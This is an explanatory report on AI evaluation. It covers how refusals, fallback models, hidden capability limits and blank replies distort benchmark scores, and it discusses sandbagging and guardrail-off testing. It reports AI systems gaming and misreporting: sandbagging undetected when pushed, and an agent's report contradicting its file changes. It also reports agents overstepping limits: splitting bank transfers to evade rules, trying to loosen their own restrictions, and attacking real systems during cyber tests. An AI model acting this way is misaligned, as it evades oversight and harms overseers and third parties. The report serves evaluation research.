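On Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 84.3% with a fallback rate of 20.9%. From those two numbers, an evaluator could have worked out that the unblocked score was between 63.4% and 100%. The actual unblocked score, from Mythos, was 88.0%, so the range was correct but far too wide to be useful. If only 2% of runs had been blocked, the range would have been at most four points wide.

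### Fable 5 in independent tests

Anthropic let a few outside organisations, including UK AISI, test Mythos 5 but did not release it to the public, so other evaluators had only Fable to work with. Vals AI ran Fable with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those scores ranked it second and 94th, respectively.

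If these two scores come from the same set of attempts, we can estimate roughly how much Fable refused. It refused at least 37.62% of the questions, because the difference between the scores consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right. It refused at most 44.44%, because it answered the other 55.56% correctly. Fable's unblocked score is therefore at least 55.56% and at most 55.56% plus the share it refused, so the upper limit is between 93.18% and 100%.

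Fable placed 94th mainly because it refused questions. It correctly answered at least 89% of the questions it didn't refuse (55.56 out of 62.38), and Opus correctly answered at least 85% of the ones Fable refused. A stronger model would probably have done about as well as Opus on those, in which case Fable's unblocked score would be close to 93% or higher. This is an inference from Opus's answers, since Fable's refusals don't show what it knows about those questions.

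Counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the Vals Index, the company's main ranking, only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, included the fallback's answers in its scores. Fable came first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 64.9 points, and fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of tasks. If the index were a plain average of right and wrong answers, Fable's score without blocking would be between about 57 and 73, a wide range compared with its lead over Opus, which The Batch gives as 3.5%. Opus in effect supplied both models' answers on the blocked tasks, so Fable's whole lead comes from the other 92%.

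On one of the ten tests, Humanity's Last Exam, Fable scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions, which gives a range of 44% to 62%. R&D World lists a score of 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools, which is within that range, though Anthropic's set-up may have been different. Artificial Analysis has since begun labeling Fable's score "with fallback". *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a later ranking in which Claude Opus 5 had 61 points, Fable 5 with fallback 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59. These gaps are so small that the order could depend on how blocked tasks are treated.

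An evaluator can't assume that similar tests will have the same refusal rate. The security company Endor Labs gave Fable 200 security-related coding tasks, and the classifiers didn't block any of them. On ProgramBench, which also has 200 tasks, they blocked every one. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, Fable still ranked first because of the fallback's answers. Since every task was blocked, Fable's own score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

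A score can also be missing for reasons unrelated to skill or refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified evaluation of Fable because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

### Figures that don't add up

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, such as reproducing a computer game or editing an animal from one video into another. The agent works on a virtual computer, and a program checks the files the agent leaves in an output folder. Those files don't show which model made them. When Fable took the test through Anthropic's Claude Code software, Opus took over in the middle of some tasks, and only a separate entry in the log recorded the switch.

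The evaluators went through the logs and separated the tasks that Fable had done alone. The Batch reports these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Opus took over from Fable | 17.6% | not reported | not reported |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | not reported |

The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit the table. With that share, Fable's overall pass rate would be

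$$0.65 \times 22.8 + 0.35 \times 17.6 = 21.0\%.$$

A figure of 22.0% would require Opus to have taken over in only about 15% of tasks. The figures may refer to different sets of tasks. The test has two leaderboards, as The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* explains, and one leaves out tasks that need commercial software or paid data. Fable may also have completed some tasks by itself after an initial refusal. Until someone publishes the task-by-task results, the 35% is too uncertain to use in a bound.

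GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done slightly better on the remaining ones, whatever their exact share. Those tasks were apparently not harder in general. Fable's lower pass rate on them is therefore more likely due to the switch to Opus, which passed only 15.8% of the others. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 38.2%.

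### Limits that users couldn't see

All these calculations depend on knowing which tasks a safeguard affected. Anthropic initially made that impossible for one subject. The system card released with Fable on 9 June 2026 described a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. When a classifier detected such a request, Fable would still answer, but less well. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists the methods the card mentioned: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or changing its weights with a small amount of extra training.

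Anthropic wrote in the card that users would not be able to see this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a test of AI research skills might consist almost entirely of the requests it affects. An evaluator would have received ordinary-looking answers, with no refusals to count and no second model in the log. A low score could have meant either that Fable was bad at AI research or that the safeguard had weakened its answers.

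Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Forethought points out that the practice conflicts with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should be open about any way it is failing to help.

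Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard, which is that people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and catch fewer harmless requests. But hiding a safeguard from attackers also makes it hard for evaluators to measure.

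On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It said it would now handle flagged requests as visibly as it handles those about cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its list of corrections. Evaluators can now count these blocks like any others, but they can't tell which answers from the first days were affected.

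Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed limits of this kind, and that they publish rules for the whole deployed system as well as the model. It adds that violations would be very hard for outsiders to detect, so the pledge would eventually need independent verification.

### When the reply is blank

A model can also return nothing, without an explanation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this in *FUSE*. They used a framework for testing dangerous capabilities to assess twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks, and three of those models in a small cybersecurity trial. In the main test of the models' defences, another AI played an attacker who applied increasing pressure over five rounds. A judge model scored each of the 298 scenarios from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance.

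The share of turns with an empty reply ranged from 0% for three of the models to 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Jin and colleagues suspect a filter between the model and the user, because the replies arrived empty but without an error message. They treated each blank as a valid refusal and gave it nearly full marks, then calculated how much this choice affected the results. The table shows the three models with the most blanks.

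| Model | Empty turns | Defence score, blanks count as refusals | Score on scenarios without blanks | Score if entirely blank scenarios count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 89.9 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 99.6 | 98.8 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 99.6 | 98.5 | 23.7 |

Opus 4 resisted much less well when its replies weren't blank, so the blanks accounted for much of its high score. The two newer models did almost as well without blanks. But only 37 of the 298 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 57 for Opus 4.8 had no blanks, and these may have been the milder ones, which is the same problem as leaving out blocked questions.

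The framework's multiple-choice knowledge test treats blanks the opposite way, marking them as wrong. A filter can therefore make a model look both safer and less knowledgeable than it is. Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% in biology, compared with 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5. Blanks could be one reason for the lower score, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

In another part of the study, which model seemed most dangerous depended on how blanks were counted. Jin and colleagues asked each model 200 technical questions with possible harmful uses and calculated its expected harm, the share of questions it answered multiplied by the average severity of its answers. Opus 4.8's answers had an average severity of 77.96, the highest of any model. It left 17% of the questions blank and openly refused 1%, so its expected harm was $0.82 \times 77.96 = 63.9$. GPT-3.5-Turbo seemed more dangerous because it answered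 every question, with an average severity of 69.6. If Opus 4.8 had filled in its blanks with answers of its usual severity, its expected harm would have been $0.99 \times 77.96 = 77.2$, higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

The study's scores are better for ranking models than for judging how safe any of them is. On a sample of 50 defence scenarios, the judge model's scores were on average 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts.

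### What an agent tried to do

For an agent with tools, a safeguard may block an action rather than an answer. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) studied this in a simulated bank. The agent could transfer money, but the rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. One version of the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers, while the other recorded them and let them through.

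When the task involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with blocking on, and completed one in 41% of cases with blocking off. Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluators underestimate risk if they measure only the harm that gets through. They are right, because a perfect block reduces that harm to zero no matter how often the agent tries.

But these two rates come from different runs, so they don't show that blocking stopped half of the attempts. Nothing was blocked in the runs behind the 41%, and the agent may have behaved differently in them. In the paper's example, it split $2,000 into two transfers with blocking off and tried to send the whole sum at once with blocking on. This is odd, since the prompt was the same and the settings should have removed any randomness from its first step. The attempt rate with blocking off would help explain the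 gap.

Both rates measure propensity, or what the agent tends to do when it has the tool, because sending $2,000 takes no more skill than sending $1,000. Without tools, the same model never suggested breaking the rules. In a hacking test, a blocked attempt is also weak evidence of capability, because the attack might have failed anyway. If the log contains the exact command, an evaluator can run it in a sandbox to see whether it works.

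Attempts also show whether a test has challenged a safeguard at all. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested a check that keeps agents from loosening their own restrictions, such as the list of folders they may write to. The agents tried to loosen them in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded, which is evidence that the safeguard works. In a separate test with six malicious web pages, no attack succeeded either, but the agents never attempted a forbidden action, so that result is not evidence that the safeguard works.

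### What to record in a log

To separate blocked answers from failed ones, a log needs at least four things:

- the model that answered each turn
- the reason each reply ended, including the category of any refusal
- every action that the agent attempted, and what happened to it
- the date of the test.

Inspect can record the first two automatically, but after one refusal the system may send later turns straight to the fallback model. Opus may then do most of a task that contains only one refusal, so evaluators have to check the model's name at every turn. When a fallback answers, Anthropic's system also doesn't report which category of safeguard blocked the original request. An evaluator who wants both the category and the fallback's answer may need to run the test twice.

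A model's refusal rate can also depend on how many times the agent retries. One of Inspect's standard agents tries again up to three times after a refusal, while another stops at the first one.

An evaluator should determine what an agent attempted from the commands it issued, and what resulted from the files or accounts it changed. The agent's own report is less reliable. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's tests, a model's reply was the opposite of what the file showed.

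The date matters because the safeguards behind a model's name can change, as Fable's biology classifier did in August. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then rereleased it with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its software engineering test on both releases. Fable's success rate fell slightly on connecting systems, from 61.33% to 59.33%, but dropped from 69.67% to 50.33% on diagnosing faults from monitoring data.

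Evaluators should also save the exact text that their software sends to the model, because some failures come from that software rather than from the model or its safeguards. Hossain and Mahmud found that their software had been putting the user's request after the actions the agent had taken in response. Some models replied that they had made the change before the user asked. After the developers fixed this and changed four default settings, one model's pass rate on a separate benchmark rose from 70% to 94% and another's from 50% to 91%.

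## How do evaluators estimate what a model could do without guardrails?

Evaluators mostly use two methods to estimate what a model could do without safeguards. They test a helpful-only model (one without safeguards) with good prompts and tools, or they train a model on the kind of task that worries them and then test it. They need these methods because a log can show which answers a safeguard blocked, but not what the model would have answered.

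Both methods produce a score that the model actually reached, which is a lower bound on its capability. But someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound, because the question is whether any user or thief could get more out of it. Let $S(e)$ be the model's score under a set-up $e$, meaning a combination of prompts, tools, budget and further training. If $E$ contains the set-ups that the evaluators tried and $U$ those that an attacker could use, the evaluators need

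$$\max_{e \in E} S(e) + m \;\ge\; \max_{u \in U} S(u),$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. If their best score is 40% and the margin is 15 points, they are claiming that no attacker would get above 55%.

Nobody can measure the right-hand side, so evaluators have to argue that the inequality holds. The argument can be convincing when the concern is a lone criminal using a company's chatbot, because a professional evaluation team has more skill, time and access than the criminal does. The argument is much harder to make for a model with published weights, because $U$ then includes whatever methods people invent over the following years. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least repeat the tests as methods improve.

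### Testing a helpful-only model

A capable model might score badly because it refuses, gives vague answers to avoid causing harm, imitates an average person's work, or holds back on purpose. The argument for helpful-only training is that it rewards full effort on a wide range of requests, including some dangerous ones, so it will expose and weaken any habit that affects many kinds of request, such as refusing. Good prompts and tools should then bring out most of what the model can do.

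The argument for relying on helpful-only training assumes that a model doesn't underperform only on the subject being tested. If a model held back only on questions about evading its own monitors, helpful-only training might never address the problem. Evaluators would need other evidence that this isn't happening, such as scores that continue the trend of earlier models. That evidence is weak for unusual skills, because nobody knows what score to expect.

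A helpful-only model is convenient because evaluators can use it for many tests. But it may differ somewhat from the model the company releases. For Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic used an earlier version.

### Training a model on the task

A model that holds back during training earns less reward, or matches the example answers less closely, so training pushes it towards full effort. Evaluators then test it on new tasks of the same kind.

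Training a model to stop holding back works only if the training tasks resemble the test closely enough that a model holding back on the test would also hold back in training. The reward also has to distinguish full effort from partial effort. This is easier for hacking, where a program can check whether an attempt worked, than for research plans, where no program can reliably tell whether a plan is the best that a model could have written. Training on examples written by people can also lower performance, because an agent that would have tried 500 variants of an approach may do worse after learning to imitate a person who carefully tried five. Even with a good reward, the training has to continue long enough to remove the habit of holding back.

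Training may also teach the model something new and so overestimate what it could already do, but for someone who needs an upper bound, an overestimate is the more cautious error.

### Checking the methods on a hidden skill

Evaluators can't tell how much of an ordinary model's capability they missed, because nobody knows its true capability. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding a skill in a model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two common types of these models. A *password-locked* model learns to answer correctly if the prompt contains a password and incorrectly if it doesn't. A *circuit-broken* model gets further training that changes both its internal activity and its answers when the password is missing, which should make the skill harder to recover. Evaluators try to recover the skill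 without the password, and compare the result with the model's score when it has the password.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested prompting, steering and further training on both types of model. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, several methods recovered the hidden knowledge, and combinations often did better than single methods. Programming skill was much harder to recover. In the circuit-broken models, only two methods worked, and both involved training.

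One likely reason is the length of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program may need dozens of correct lines. If a method restores normal behaviour on 98% of lines, and the errors are independent, a 30-line program is correct only about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30}$). Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to performance on hacking and other long tasks, which evaluators often most want to measure.

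Steering failed in the Elicitation Game, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a version that worked. On multiple-choice questions, this version matched further training in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also recovered hidden programming skill in three models specialised in code. The earlier failure was therefore due to how the researchers had applied steering. An evaluator who relied on the older version could have concluded that these models lacked skills they had.

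The skills hidden in these models may also have been too easy to uncover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if a few prompts are enough to reveal a model's secret, we learn little about how well the same method would work on a more capable model. Prompting or further training revealed the secrets of most earlier models, but these methods work far less well on a new model the team built.

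### Five models, two of them hiding something

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators can also tell which models are sandbagging, meaning performing below their ability to conceal it. One team prepared five models. A second team had 160 working hours to examine them without training them, then 80 more hours in which it could train them. The table shows how confident the second team was that each model was sandbagging.

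| Model | What it was hiding | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Skills in many areas | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hacking skill only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. (The percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win, the testers had to be at least 90% sure about the sandbaggers and at most 50% about the others.)

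Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Its mistakes looked natural because a weaker model would have made similar ones. The testers wrote that it was the only model they would deploy. Yew was a copy of that smaller model, padded with layers that did nothing. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious when it did badly.

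Prompting misled the evaluators because some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's.

Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full skill of both sandbagging models. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed it only afterwards. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing, although it had worked on programming in the Elicitation Game. Evaluators can't assume that a method that works on one model with hidden skills will work on another.

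The single example sometimes raised scores by more than the models had been hiding. It raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models got close to 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves from the example.

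These gains are a serious problem for detecting deception, since honest models improve too, but they matter less for estimating capability. Baobab's extra 10 points suggest that its first score was too low, whatever the reason, and only a gain like the one in noughts and crosses has to be thrown out. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task to remove possible sandbagging, though they consider detecting it an unsolved problem. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to serve its own goals.

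### What modified models reveal about the worst case

Tests that use only prompts can underestimate a model, because a better prompt might bring out more. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues sought a more cautious estimate by comparing five kinds of attack that used only prompts with six that changed the model itself. They ran these attacks on models that had already been through attempts to remove harmful knowledge.

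The success rate of attacks that changed the model gave a conservative estimate of how often prompt attacks that the researchers had set aside would succeed. For example, if modified models revealed dangerous knowledge in 30% of tests, evaluators could expect a new prompt to succeed at most 30% of the time. This pattern held for the attacks the researchers tried, but an unusually clever prompt could still exceed the estimate.

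Such a test is realistic for models with published weights, as in the study of the safety gap, but deliberately pessimistic for a company that keeps its weights private, because ordinary users can't change the model. Che and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training could undo the effects of the best methods for removing knowledge. In October 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leaving dangerous data out of the training of protein models was effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

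### Prompts, tools and budgets

A model without guardrails can still score far below its capability because of a badly worded prompt or a missing tool.

Small losses of this kind add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) consider nine factors, among them tools, reasoning mode and the software around the model. If each one leaves 95% of the model's performance, the model keeps

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63,$$

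or 63%. A model that could solve 80 of 100 tasks would solve about 50, although no single factor looks important. If each factor leaves 90%, the model keeps only 39%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, so that each removes the same share of performance regardless of the others. But if each of the nine factors blocks 5 tasks out of 100, the total depends on how much they overlap. 95 tasks remain if they all block the same 5, and only 55 remain if each blocks a different 5. One factor can also make up for another, as when an agent with a large budget writes a tool it lacks. Factors can also make each other worse, as when a model can either look up a fact or work it out, and loses little if testers remove one option but a lot if they remove both.

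Gringras and Salahshoor also took rough values for the nine factors from public comparisons and multiplied them to get about 0.12. That would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score on the human-checked version of SWE-bench from 80.8% to roughly 10%. But four of the comparisons changed the model as well as the factor. The tools comparison, for instance, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, so part of the apparent loss is a difference between models.

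Readers often can't check for such losses. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that tested language models, and only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

The computing budget is especially important because every test of an agent has to stop at some point. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits changes how capable agents appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to improve. Earlier that year, AISI and the security company Irregular found that larger token budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. A limit that was generous for last year's models can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate how much this year's models have improved.

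### Which version do testers use?

For its 5.1 models, Anthropic assessed overall risk using Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The conclusion also covers Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. However, Mythos 5.1 still has some safeguards, and these may have lowered some scores.

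Refusals can even make a more capable model score lower than a weaker one. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and Sol solved 34. If the models had refused these challenges at those rates, with refusals spread evenly across solvable and unsolvable challenges, Astra would have solved about 7 and Sol about 14.

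Astra's score makes it unlikely that refusals interfered much. But Irregular's description of the set-up doesn't include the state of the safeguards, so readers can't tell whether 86 is close to the most Astra could have solved.

After AI agents had attacked real systems during tests, AISI ran simulations before Astra's public release in early September 2026 to see whether Astra would do the same. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI turned the cyber classifiers off because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to count. These simulations tested propensity, and AISI also turned the classifiers off for its next big test of capability.

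### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no planted weakness for the model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to obtain an administrator's stored password data from the research department, and it received no other guidance.

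Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, report these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

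AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results therefore show what someone might achieve if the safeguards failed, and AISI states that they don't reflect what the public versions would do. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

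Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems to respond to intrusions. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the outer computers. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Zorz adds that the goal was narrow.

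Other features suggest that the test understates what the models can do. According to Zorz, AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. And because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, the test can't show how well the model would do against harder networks.

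Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove a 100% success rate, because a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. For GPT-6 Astra, it is also unclear whether the runs that didn't finish would have succeeded.

The test also shows how much the measured success rate depends on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped all twelve runs at that point, the published success rate would have been around 50%, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the limit. With a much lower cap, the rate might have been zero.

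### What a failed attempt leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than Astra's successes. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may be due to the model, the software around it or the budget. Repeating the test helps only a little, because ten failures in ten runs are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% in the same set-up and put no limit on the rate in a different one.

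A model may also fail evaluations on purpose, or "sandbag". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This shows only that Astra can sandbag when pushed, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But it means that evaluators can't rule out sandbagging just by reading the model's written reasoning.

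If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its scores on them may look oddly low next to the rest, but if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. Oak held back on a few tasks and Cedar on many, and each fooled experienced testers in one of the two phases.

The best method so far is to train the model on the task, but this requires correct examples or a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. Evaluators may have neither when the model's abilities exceed their own.

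## When should guardrails stay on during a test?

A hospital choosing an AI model to explain lab results can only buy the version with safeguards, so a score measured without them is of little use. A government worried about stolen weights needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. People often disagree about which version to test because they have different decisions in mind.

### The argument for testing what users get

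People use a model together with its classifiers, its fallback and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. If a classifier blocks a hospital's harmless question about a virus, the hospital gets no benefit from what the model knows about viruses, and only a test with the classifier on will reveal that.

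A company that relies on safeguards to prevent harm also has to test them. If it claims that its classifiers stop people from getting help with nerve agents, evaluators have to leave the classifiers on and send both open and disguised requests for that help.

The software around a model can change its propensities too. In a hacking test, a model's tendency to try to break into the computers around it can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Evaluators who test only the bare model could greatly overestimate how often customers would see this behaviour.

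### The argument for testing without safeguards

A score measured with guardrails on is valid only while those guardrails stay as they were during the test. A developer may retune them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, or lift them for selected customers, as it did with Mythos 5. Attackers may also get past them through jailbreaks, theft of the weights, or services that let customers fine-tune a model, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They add that Google's fine-tuning service accepted any training data for Gemini 1.5 at the time, which made it trivial to remove the model's safeguards.

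Some models never get the public safeguards because the developer uses them only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule to test only the version users get would not have covered this prototype, since it had no outside users.

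A reassuring result also applies to more situations if the model was tested without safeguards. If the model can't help with a nerve agent even with its safeguards off, it matters much less whether someone finds a jailbreak.

### Matching the test to the decision

The guarded test measures deployed performance and the unguarded test measures capability. An estimate of misuse needs both, and it also needs the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If that share is $q$, and attacks succeed at rate $G$ with the safeguards working and $U$ without them, the overall success rate is

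$$(1-q)\,G + q\,U.$$

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the unguarded score $U$ was 88%, and the guarded score $G$ was presumably zero with flagged requests blocked. If one attacker in 20 got past the safeguards, 4.4% of attacks would succeed, and if half did, 44% would. Only $U$ matters for a thief with the weights, since $q$ is then 1. A customer who never tries to get around the safeguards has a $q$ of 0, so only $G$ matters.

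| Decision | Version to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public release through an app or online service | The finished product, including attempts to defeat its safeguards, and the model without safeguards | The safeguards may work, but they may also fail |
| Access for trusted customers | The version those customers will get, and the model without safeguards | The public version would understate what these customers can do |
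| Internal use | The model with the tools, permissions and monitoring it will have inside the company | Internal copies may lack the public product's safeguards |
| Publishing the weights | The model without safeguards, before and after further training | Anyone can remove the safeguards and retrain the model |
| Choosing a product | The product as the buyer will run it, including any fallback | The buyer receives nothing else |

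The right version to test for internal use is the hardest to determine, because staff may give a model new tools or permissions at any time. A test run before such a change is weak evidence of what the model might do afterwards.

### The proposal to report both results

Bowen and Dombrowski, of the FAR.AI team that measured the safety gap, proposed with their colleagues that AI companies publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. They define a "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses nothing and ideally shows its full capability. Such a model may not exist, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, the company would have to make a helpful-only model for the test.

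The advice to developers depends on the combination of the two results:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Online access and open weights are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but more capable successors will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Online access may be safe, but the weights need strong protection | No release until the safeguards are much stronger |

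Bowen and colleagues also looked at what companies had published by early 2025:

| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with figures | Yes, with figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version that it did not define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, with no indication of which version it covered | Same sentence |
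| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", which could mislead readers because the models still refused some requests. Independent evaluators mostly tested versions with guardrails, possibly because they had no access to others. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 and AISI's recent hacking tests show that some of this has since changed.

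To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues compared four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models hardly ever refuse. They then rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions, 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower, at 55% and 45%. Evaluators would need both tests to see that o1 differs from GPT-4o mainly in compliance and from Gemini mainly in knowledge.

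*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, applies example limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. Under those limits, o1 is fit for controlled online access, while GPT-4o needs better safeguards first. The researchers acknowledge that the limits are arbitrary. With a knowledge limit of 80%, all four models would pass the capability check, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would mainly be a warning about its successors.

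The compliance figures also come from only 39 requests. A model that complies with five of them has a measured rate of 13%, but its true rate could be as high as about 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and the other models is too large to be chance, but 39 requests are too few to establish that the others' true rates are below 20%.

One objection to the proposal is that a single convincing argument for safety should be enough, so if a model can't help build a weapon, there is no need to measure how often it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate shows whether the company's safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. That is a good reason to measure refusals, but a weaker reason to delay a harmless model until the test is done. They also acknowledge that a helpful-only model is a security risk and that the company has to store and guard it.

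More seriously, the proposal deals mainly with people who misuse a model and barely covers harm that a model does on its own initiative during the test, which happened twice in July 2026.

### What happened when AISI lifted the limits

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges in simulated computer networks. AISI wanted to know what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models, so it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access, which they also needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

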